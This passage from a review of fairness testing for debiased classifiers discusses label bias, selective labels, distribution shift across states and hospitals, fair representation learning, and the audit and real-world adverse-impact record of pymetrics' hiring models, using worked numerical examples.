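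The researchers also put selection bias back into the data. In the audit, knowing Spanish raised the chance of a callback and was equally common at every age. They dropped applicants until 90% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones listed Spanish. After resampling, the random forest had a gap of −0.08 on the original labels and +0.145 on repaired ones. The neural network had a gap of −0.11 on the original labels and +0.27 on the repaired ones. A tester with the original labels would have concluded that the network discriminated against younger applicants.

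### How far to trust the repaired labels

These results show that the choice of test labels can reverse a conclusion. They are weaker evidence of how much discrimination remained, because nobody knows which of the employers' decisions depended on age and the repaired labels are therefore estimates.

How the repair chooses labels may exaggerate the gap. Among younger applicants, it cancels the callbacks that a random forest attributes most strongly to youth. A similar forest under test is likely to have selected the same people, who then count as new false positives. Among older applicants, the published algorithm relabels those with the smallest estimated age effect, although its aim of finding people whom age held back suggests choosing those with the largest. The people it chooses tend to be those the forest scored highly despite their age, so relabelling them removes false positives from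 the older group and widens the gap. Choosing those with the largest effect could have narrowed it.

The size of the reported shift, 0.073, is also hard to explain. From the published counts, equalising the callback rates takes about 400 label changes in each age group, or 2% of all labels. Even if the resampled forest had selected everyone whose label changed, its gap would have moved by only about 0.05, from −0.031 to roughly +0.02. The code may change more labels than the published rule requires, or the two reported gaps may come from separately trained models.

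The gap of 0.017 calls for particular caution because the same repair produced both the training and test labels. If the repair makes a systematic mistake, a model trained on those labels will learn it, and the test will count it as correct. *False Confidence* (2026) measured this effect in medical imaging. A model that outlined bones in the neck scored about 0.97 against labels from a closely related model, but only about 0.89 against experts' labels. The paper recommends checking how similar the source of the labels is to the model under test.

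Equal callback rates are the right target when both age groups are equally qualified. In the experiment with Spanish, the groups are not equally qualified if Spanish is useful in the job and far more younger applicants speak it. A repair that forces the rates to match then overcorrects, which may explain part of the jump from −0.11 to +0.27.

Finally, the study covers one dataset and one trait, and its models were poor at predicting callbacks. Without debiasing, they had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. They were about 78% accurate, but rejecting everyone would have been 84% accurate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that a tool with little competence can look neutral, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to a better screening tool. Sariola and colleagues also focus on false positive rates, which do not show how often a model misses older people who merit a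 callback.

### Evidence from data with two sets of labels

Other researchers have tested the main conclusion with labels they did not have to estimate, so it does not depend on this repair alone. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, started with records of students who had all sat an exam. They then asked people to predict each student's grade from limited information, expecting stereotypes of boys as lazy to affect the answers. Every student therefore has both a real result and a prediction biased against boys. Exam results may be biased too, but every student had a chance to show what they could do, unlike a job applicant whom nobody hires.

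In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used ten debiasing methods to train models on the biased predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the same kind of biased labels, the trade-off most papers report, but more accurate when tested against the exam results. Methods that had looked better on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) used data on the same students and found that biased test labels made competing methods look better than they were.

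Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, added bias to data that had almost none. They took records of online students, among whom women and men passed at similar rates, and lowered the men's scores before deciding who had passed. The two methods that did best on the original labels, both of which change decisions about borderline cases, looked poor on the biased labels. Three others looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. One of these was the well-known equalized odds technique, which relies on the recorded outcomes to decide what to change.

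More label bias can make a model look fairer. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) raised the level of label bias against one group from 50% to 75% in an experiment on celebrity photographs. The measured gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

### When rejected people have no outcome

The label is often missing. A bank never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve.

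The screening example shows how this can hide a gap. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 qualified applicants, and managers hired 400 from group A but only 300 from group B. A tool trained on the managers' decisions selects 90% of the qualified people they hired and 30% of the qualified people they rejected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and hired in the past, selected by the tool | 360 of 400 | 270 of 300 |
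| Qualified and rejected in the past, selected by the tool | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| True positive rate among past hires | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True positive rate among all qualified applicants | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The employer has outcomes only for past hires, so it measures a gap of zero when the true gap is 12 percentage points. The test leaves out the people the managers treated worst. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that historical decisions can exclude the groups for whom fairness matters most.

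One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from those of similar people who were accepted. This works if the recorded information explains the past decisions, but not if managers also reacted to something unrecorded, such as an applicant's manner at interview. The estimates also add errors to the fairness measure, a problem that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses.

Another approach uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. If applications reach managers more or less at random, a lenient manager hires some people whom a strict manager would have rejected, and their outcomes show how such people perform. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) credits this idea to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). In its own medical setting, treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded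 recovery, and experts judge what would have happened to the others.

A tester who doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions can report a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reviews recent work that does this. When the stakes are low enough, the most direct solution is to collect the missing outcomes. An employer could interview a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. A bank could lend small sums to some applicants just below its cutoff, although it would learn little about people far below.

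### Which definitions need trustworthy labels

Label quality affects the common fairness definitions differently, which matters when a tester chooses among them.

| Definition | Outcomes the test needs | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and the impact ratio | None | None |
| Equal opportunity | Who merits selection, including people rejected in the past | Can hide, create or reverse a gap |
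| Equalized odds | The true outcome for everyone | Can hide, create or reverse a gap |
| Predictive parity | The true outcome for everyone the new tool selects | Can hide, create or reverse a gap; the most fragile in tests by Fawkes and colleagues |

Wrong labels don't affect demographic parity, because it compares only selection rates. With audit data, where the groups are equally qualified by design, a tester can compare selection rates without the repair. But demographic parity still depends on who is in the data. Legast and colleagues found that selection bias distorted all five of their measures, and the gap in selection rates most of all. In one of their scenarios, weaker members of the disadvantaged group were missing from the test data, as happens when women apply for a job only if they are very well qualified. The model then looked fairer than it was, because it selected a larger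 share of the women in the test than it would have from a representative group.

The other definitions are still usable if the tester checks how many wrong labels it would take to change the result. Fogliato and colleagues give formulas for this. Suppose m people whom the records call unqualified are in fact qualified, and there are no errors in the other direction. The true positive rate must then lie between these limits:

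lowest = qualified selected ÷ (all qualified + m)

highest = (qualified selected + m) ÷ (all qualified + m)

In the first section's example, the debiased tool selected 400 of the 500 people in group B recorded as qualified, a true positive rate of 0.80. If the records missed another 50 qualified people, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on how many of those 50 the tool selected. Group A's rate is 0.80, so the measured gap is zero, but the actual gap could be as large as seven points against group B or two points in its favour. The share of qualified people among those selected could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, while the selection rate would still be 0.50.

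Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, where the label is arrest, not crime. They supposed that white and Black defendants reoffended equally often but that police arrested white defendants less often. Then 12% of the white defendants would have reoffended without being caught. Under most assumptions about which defendants those were, the racial gaps in the tool's performance would be larger than the recorded ones.

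The formulas do not show how many labels are wrong, and fairness measures are little help in estimating this. Hinnefeld and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, added label bias to a dataset in which the groups' true base rates differed, and most of the six measures they tried barely changed. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, nobody can detect label bias from observational data alone, because biased labels and real differences between groups look the same. It suggests running an experiment, comparing the labels with another outcome or examining part of the data more closely. For a hiring tool, an employer could remove names and ages from a few hundred past applications and have several new reviewers judge them. The share of rejections they overturn in each group gives a rough value for m, though these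 reviewers may be prejudiced too.

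## What a change of population does to a debiased model

Even with correct labels, a fairness test describes only the people in the test data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. Such a shift can leave a debiased model as fair as it was or undo the correction, depending on what has changed and how fairness is defined.

### Which definitions survive which change

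In the first section's example, the debiased tool selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, and half of each group is qualified. Suppose the employer starts using it in a region where only 300 of group B's 1,000 applicants are qualified, and group A is unchanged. If group B's qualified applicants have the same kinds of CV as before, and so do its unqualified applicants, the tool selects 240 of the 300 qualified applicants and 140 of the 700 unqualified ones.

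Equalized odds still holds, because the true and false positive rates are still 0.8 and 0.2. But group B's selection rate falls from 0.50 to 0.38, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76, and the share of those selected who are qualified falls from 0.80 to 0.63. The unchanged tool now fails demographic parity, predictive parity and the four-fifths rule.

When both groups have the same error rates, the size of the gap in selection rates follows from

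demographic parity gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in base rates

which here is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A more accurate tool would have a larger gap. With a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, it would select 50% of group A and 32% of group B, and the impact ratio would be 0.64.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* and also test it. They trained some models for demographic parity and others for equalized odds, all on data with equal base rates, then deleted up to 75% of the positive cases from one group in the test data. In the models trained for demographic parity, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The models trained for equalized odds kept a small equalized odds gap (0.05 before, 0.03 after), but their demographic parity gap grew from 0.01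 to 0.32. Because they deleted cases at random, the remaining people resembled the original ones by design. The experiment therefore agrees with the proof but can't show how often real populations change in this way.

The mix of people within a group can also change while its base rate stays at 0.5. Suppose the tool selects 90% of qualified people in group B with an unbroken work history but only 40% of those with a career break. In the test data, 100 of the 500 qualified people had a break, so the tool selected 360 + 40 = 400 of the 500. In the new region, 250 of the 500 have had a break, so the tool selects 225 + 100 = 325. The true positive rate drops from 0.80 to 0.65, although the tool selects each kind of qualified applicant at the same rate as before. If the false positive rate stays at 0.2, the impact ratio is 0.85, so the tool still passes the four-fifths rule.

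A third kind of shift changes how features relate to outcomes. Suppose the job changes, and some skills that used to qualify people in group B no longer do. The same people apply, and the tool selects the same 500, but only 350 of them are now qualified. It also rejects 150 people who are qualified. The selection rates and the impact ratio are unchanged, but the true positive rate falls to 0.70 and the false positive rate rises to 0.30.

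The table compares these cases. The figures for group A are those in the first row throughout.

| Change in group B | Selection rate | Impact ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Half as many applicants, otherwise the same | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Base rate falls to 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
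| More qualified people with career breaks | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Different skills qualify people | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give the general conditions under which a tool's fairness gaps stay the same from one place to another. Let X be the information the tool receives about a person, S the person's group and Y the true outcome. The demographic parity gap stays the same if P(X | S) is the same in both places, and the equalized odds gap stays the same if P(X | Y, S) is the same in both.

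These conditions are stricter than they may appear. An employer who knows only that group B's base rate has fallen to 0.3 can't conclude that equalized odds still holds. For example, a competitor may have hired away the strongest candidates, so that the qualified people who remain are borderline cases whom the tool often rejects. The true positive rate would then fall along with the base rate.

A change in the groups' relative sizes, the second row of the table, is the only change listed that leaves every definition intact. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) offer a training method whose fairness guarantee covers any such change, even if the developer doesn't know the new proportions. They call changes in group shares the primary driver of bias in deployment. If they are right, the guarantee would be valuable, but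 in the medical studies below, much more than the groups' sizes had changed.

### Group thresholds in other states and later years

Group thresholds are especially sensitive to a change of population because each cutoff is fitted to one set of scores. Suppose a developer finds that half of group A scores above 60 and half of group B above 50, and uses those cutoffs to equalise selection rates. In another region, group B's scores may be as high as group A's. The same cutoffs then admit, say, 65% of group B and 50% of group A, which gives group A an impact ratio of 0.77. In a third region, group B's scores may be lower than in the developer's data, and its cutoff will not be low enough to equalise the rates.

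Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, used US census data to test how a debiased model performs on a new population. They built new datasets to replace the ageing Adult dataset, covering every state for each year from 2014 to 2018. They trained a model on one state's data to predict high incomes, as in Adult, adjusted its cutoffs by race until it met demographic parity there, and tested it in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the parity gap both varied substantially, in either direction, and a model that met parity in its home state could fail to meet it elsewhere.

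The effects of debiasing on fairness and accuracy also varied between states when each model was trained and tested in the same state. One pre-processing method cut the parity gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Group thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by closer to 5% in others. A result from one state is therefore a poor guide to how the same method will perform in another, even if the developer refits it there.

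Ding and colleagues also compared a single correction for the whole country with a separate one for each state. They measured the gap between the shares of white and Black people predicted to have a high income.

| Method | One national model: accuracy | One national model: gap | Separate state models: accuracy | Separate state models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
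| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Local correction gains a percentage point of accuracy at almost the same gap, but the improvement probably comes from local training rather than local cutoffs, because the models without debiasing gained as much. The national gap of 0.3 points is also an average, so gaps in opposite directions in two states can cancel out while still affecting applicants in both.

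The models held up better over time than across locations. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the demographic parity gap barely changed, with or without debiasing. That is encouraging for a developer who can't retrain every year. However, the period was short and contained no recession, and demographic parity can hold steady while the relation between features and outcomes changes, as in the last row of the earlier table.

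A developer who knows the new population's base rates can try to reset the cutoffs. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes a method that uses estimates of those rates when choosing cutoffs. It is designed for cases in which the base rates have changed but the characteristics of qualified people, and of unqualified people, have stayed the same.

Resetting the cutoffs also can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. In the region where only 300 people in group B are qualified, equal selection rates require selecting 500 people from that group, at least 200 of them unqualified. If a lower cutoff admits 270 qualified and 230 unqualified people, the impact ratio returns to 1.0. But the true positive rate becomes 0.90 and the false positive rate 0.33, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 in group A, so equalized odds no longer holds. The employer has to decide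 which definition matters before choosing a cutoff.

### Models that moved between hospitals

Medicine offers the best measurements, because several hospitals have released records that include patients' age and sex. Schrouff and colleagues studied two models, the first of which identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and measured accuracy as how often the correct condition was among its top three predictions. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same service, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

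No one had debiased this model, so the result shows that apparent fairness can disappear, not that a correction failed. To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the ages and sexes of the two sets of patients, weighted the records so that these matched, and checked whether the frequency of conditions still differed. They treated the photographs in a similar way. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed, so none of the requirements for fairness to carry over was met.

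The researchers did test a correction on the second model, which uses the first day's records to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients in the general intensive care units of a Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. They then adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups.

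| Gap between age groups | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 points | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds | Similar to cardiac units | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The correction worked almost perfectly in the general units, where the researchers had fitted it, but made the model less fair in the cardiac units. A version corrected for demographic parity also had a slightly larger gap in the cardiac units than the original model. The likely reason is that the original model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units but better than others in the cardiac units, so a correction that helped this group in the general units would add to its advantage in the cardiac units. The age gap was about the same size in both places before the correction, so a developer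 who compared only its size would not have seen this problem coming.

This was a severe test, because a hospital would expect heart patients to differ from general ones, but it is only a single case, with records from 2001 to 2012. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks, four traits (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, four of which aim to reduce bias or the influence of group membership. They then tested every model on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

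On the Boston images, an ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients, and several debiasing methods closed the gap with little loss of accuracy. To see whether fairness carried over, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere. A correlation near 1 means that the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, and a negative correlation means that they tended to be among the less fair elsewhere.

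The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and trait, and positive but below 0.5 in another three. Accuracy carried over in every combination, so a developer can't assume that a model that stays accurate at a new hospital also stays fair. But fairness carried over reasonably well in the remaining eight combinations, so a test on home data still has some value. The evidence on race is thinner than the number of datasets suggests, because only the Californian images came with patients' race.

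In one example from Yang and colleagues, an ordinary model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 3.9 percentage points among women but only 0.8 among men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. In such cases, they suggest reducing the effect of the shift on the group it harms most, which requires some data from the new hospital.

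They also asked which model a developer should choose when only home data is available. Among models of acceptable accuracy, those whose internal representations revealed the least about a patient's group had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than the model with the smallest gap in Boston. (A representation is the list of numbers from which a model's last step calculates its answer.) The paper reports very small p-values for this advantage, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages based on only 42 test settings, so they overstate how certain the ranking is.

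Recent work on newer kinds of model supports the same conclusion. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) tested five ways of adapting image models to chest X-rays and skin photographs from new sources, and found that the adapted models' fairness was unstable. The paper proposes a rival method that uses text as well as images, so there was an incentive to find this instability.

Most developers never run such a test. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of bias reduction in medicine from 2018 to 2024. Only four tested their method on independent data from another institution or population, and a fifth did so in part. None reported on a system in clinical use. Several of the 16 dealt with imbalances between diseases or hospitals rather than between groups of people, so there is even less evidence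 on group fairness.

### When removing group information helps

Developers have long been advised to prefer models that encode little about a person's group. In fair representation learning, a developer trains the model so that nobody can recover a person's group from its internal representation, for example through adversarial debiasing. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked when fair representation learning can improve a model's accuracy for each group, which is what matters most in diagnosis.

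Removing group information from a model provably can't improve its accuracy when the training and test data come from the same population. A well-trained model encodes group information only if it helps prediction on the training data. If it does, it also helps on the test data, so removing it lowers accuracy. If it doesn't, the model won't encode it and there is nothing to remove. The proof assumes ideal training with unlimited data. It also doesn't show that the method fails to equalise selection rates, which was the method's original purpose.

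The usual benchmark design, a random split of one dataset, therefore can't reveal any gain in accuracy from these methods beyond chance or an imperfectly trained baseline. A gain is possible only if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model is used. Jones and colleagues distinguish three sources of such bias:

- a disease looks different in different groups
- it is more common in one group
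- doctors label the groups differently

They created each kind in medical images by altering, deleting or relabelling cases from one group. They then tested the models on unaltered images. The experiments included 660 training runs across 11 combinations of dataset and trait.

Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias was of the first kind and the group was easy to recognise from the images. It gave little benefit with the other two kinds. When the group was hard to recognise, removing the information often reduced accuracy substantially for both groups, perhaps because the features that reveal the group were hard to separate from those that reveal the disease. A developer can check in advance how easy the group is to recognise by training a model to predict it. Finding out which kind of bias is present is harder, and real data may contain all three. The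 researchers had to introduce the biases themselves, because real datasets with a known bias and an unbiased counterpart are scarce.

In the X-ray study, by contrast, removing group information gave the smallest gaps at new hospitals. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things, and a method can narrow the gap between groups while lowering accuracy for both. Parikh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier successes came from methods that removed only part of the information.

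If the base rate of illness is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, a perfect model flags 50% of A and 30% of B. A model whose representations have the same distribution in both groups must flag the same share of each, so it makes mistakes. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in base rates, and the mistakes may all fall on one group. Matching the representations only among people with the same outcome instead leads to equalized odds and lets selection rates differ.

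The table shows the equalized odds gap that remained with each approach in seven tasks. The researchers first widened the difference in base rates by deleting half of one group's positive cases from both the training and test data.

| Task | Ordinary model | Matched across whole groups | Matched within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
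| Crime in US communities | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Credit in Taiwan | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Matching across whole groups made error rates less equal in four tasks and more equal in three, including both X-ray tasks. In the X-ray tasks, the ordinary model encoded the patient's group almost perfectly, and the method removed much, but not all, of this information. This fits Parikh and colleagues' explanation and the earlier X-ray study. COMPAS fits less well, because there the method removed nearly all the information about race and still narrowed the gap in error rates.

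Matching within each outcome did better in every task but one, where some of the subgroups had fewer than 80 records. It also reduced accuracy less and, unlike the other approach, stays fair when base rates change. It is the better choice of the two for a developer who expects base rates to differ between sites, but it relies on recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

### Can statistics predict whether debiasing will transfer?

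Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, is more optimistic. Mehta argues that unfairness, misleading correlations and imbalanced data are versions of one problem, and that a debiasing method which works on one dataset will work on another with an equivalent bias. The paper measures bias as the mutual information between a model's decision and a person's group, given the true outcome. This quantity is zero when equalized odds holds and grows as the decision depends more strongly on the group. Mehta claims that, under certain conditions, two problems with similar values will have similar accuracy for their worst-served groups.

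If that were right, a developer could measure the bias in a new setting, find a dataset with the same value and use the method that worked there. Mehta reports that, for six pairs of datasets, the predicted differences in worst-group accuracy were within about half a percentage point of the observed differences. Debiasing methods trained on one dataset and applied to another came within 2.6 points of methods trained from scratch.

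A basic difficulty with the theory, however, is that equal bias doesn't imply equal accuracy. The example's tool, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, has zero bias by this measure and classifies 80% of people in each group correctly. A tool with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 also has zero bias but classifies only 60% correctly.

The paper also overstates what one of its formulas shows. The formula converts the strength of a misleading correlation into an "equivalent" imbalance in the data. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures of waterbirds show water, as do 5 of 100 pictures of landbirds. The formula gives an imbalance of 19 to 1, but that is already the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds among the pictures with water (95 to 5). In a symmetrical case like this, the formula only restates a ratio in the data and predicts nothing about a second dataset.

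The experiments don't settle the matter either, because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. In the paper's test of its predictions, worst-group accuracy differs by 5.1 points between a dataset of celebrity photographs and one of online comments, but its results for individual methods show a difference of 10 to 12 points. For the celebrity photographs and Adult, it reports a difference of 3.7 points, yet an ordinary model scores 47.2% on one and 71.2% on the other. The paper also describes applying a method trained on the photographs directly to Adult's census records, without explaining how an image model could process a table of ages and occupations. The theorem itself requires both problems to have the same kind of input.

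Even a sound version of the theory would save an employer little work. To calculate this measure of bias for a new population, a tester needs the tool's decisions and the applicants' groups and true outcomes. The same data are enough to calculate each group's true and false positive rates directly.

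## Debiased systems measured in use: job screening and welfare checks

Outside researchers rarely see what a debiased system decided about real people. Two exceptions are the hiring software of pymetrics, a US company, and a model the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. Both organisations tested their debiased models before release, and both models showed gaps between groups in use.

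### How pymetrics tested its models

Applicants to an employer that uses pymetrics play at least 12 online games, which measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how pymetrics built its models. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best performers in a job played the games first. Pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish their results from those of a sample of earlier players, and the model scored applicants by how closely they resembled the successful employees.

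Even though the models did not use race or gender as inputs, a model trained on mostly white and male employees can still favour white men if groups tend to play the games differently. pymetrics therefore searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and also kept selection rates similar. It measured those rates on a separate set of people, typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender, with an equal share from each protected group. Each model needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8 with the cut-off at both the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, the usual boundaries between "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". If no model passed, pymetrics did not release one.

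Testing at two cut-offs is sensible because the impact ratio usually falls as the cut-off rises. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than group A's. The impact ratio is then 0.85 if the top half of all players pass, 0.79 if the top 30% pass, and 0.70 if the top 10% pass.

Equal group sizes in the test set do little harm, because group sizes alone don't change selection rates unless the mix of groups shifts a percentile cut-off. A bigger problem is that the players in each group had applied for other jobs, often at other companies, and might have played differently from the people who would apply for this one.

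pymetrics also used the same players to guide its search for features and to test the finished model, so a model could pass partly by fitting chance patterns in that set. This effect was probably small. With about 2,000 people in each racial group and half of them passing, the impact ratio has a typical error of only about 0.03.

### What the auditors checked

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University audited this process. pymetrics agreed to pay the university $104,465 for the work. The contract gave the company 30 days to review the findings before publication but no right to edit them. Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that the audit team alone wrote the final report and that the lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's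 methods or results.

The auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed models, and received the full data for one. They confirmed that the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and used race and gender only for testing. They then invented data about an employer's staff to try to get a biased model through, but failed. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading an untested model, but a second employee had to review a checklist of more than 100 questions before release.

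The auditors also looked at missing data. Black players had more gaps in their game results than other players, and pymetrics filled every gap with the median for all players. The auditors retested one model using more accurate ways to fill the gaps, and this made little difference. The model met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed. Their verdict covers the procedure before release, but not the company's yearly retesting of released models on real applicants. They had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender. They also did not study whether the games predict performance at work.

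The auditors, Wilson and colleagues, could not establish whether the test players resembled future applicants, and warned that the bias tests might be flawed if they differed. pymetrics showed them that the players came from 191 countries and that its models covered 16 of 23 major occupational groups. This variety is reassuring, but the players can still differ from the applicants for a particular job. The auditors considered the yearly retesting a reasonable safeguard because pymetrics said it replaced any model that failed.

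### The record from 4.2 million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data but could not veto the research.

Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its publications. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read, so they treated applicants who weren't recommended as rejected. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

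| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio from pooled rates | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Average impact ratio across positions | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Positions analysed | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
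| Positions with adverse impact, corrected for running many tests | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (corrected) | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled. When positions are examined individually, 82 show adverse impact against Black applicants and 47 against Asian applicants, even after the correction. Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of the 82 positions, and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one of the 47.

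If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded, or 29% of all those they submitted. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or 25%.

The affected positions made up about a tenth of the total but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they were large. They drew an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, against at most 170 at the other positions analysed. This is partly because a gap is easier to detect statistically when there are more applicants. If a model selects 58% of one group and 44% of another, a ratio of 0.76, the difference is not significant with 50 applicants in each group but clearly is with 500. Some smaller positions may therefore have had gaps just as wide that the test could not confirm.

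Results also varied by occupation. After the correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. By gender alone, only 17 positions (1.75%) showed adverse impact against women. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a combination the audit had left out. That figure is not directly comparable with the others, because it is based on comparing each group's rate with the highest among eight groups instead of four, and the highest rate tends to rise with the number of groups.

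### Pooled and per-position ratios

A gap between groups can disappear when an analyst combines data from different jobs. Suppose 500 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio, group A | Impact ratio, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 300 (60%) | 330 (66%) | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 (60%) | 530 (53%) | 1.0 | 0.88 |
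| Average of the two ratios | | | 0.95 | 0.83 |

When the jobs are pooled, group B has an impact ratio of 0.88 and the tool passes. But it fails in job 1, and the higher selection rate in job 2 does not help applicants for job 1.

The last two rows also show why the same records give two different ratios for Black applicants, 0.90 and 0.84. Dividing the pooled selection rates, 52.5% by 58.3%, gives 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues report 0.839, which they call a "microaverage across positions". They do not give the formula, but the ratio for white applicants is a strong clue. White applicants had the highest pooled rate, so their pooled ratio is 1.0 by definition, but their reported ratio is 0.962. That can happen only if the comparison group changes from position to position, as it does in the example, where group A averages 0.95.

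An average of this kind tends to be lower than the pooled ratio, partly because of chance. When a position has few applicants, some group will have the highest selection rate by luck alone, which lowers every other group's ratio. The counts of positions with significant adverse impact are therefore better evidence than the average.

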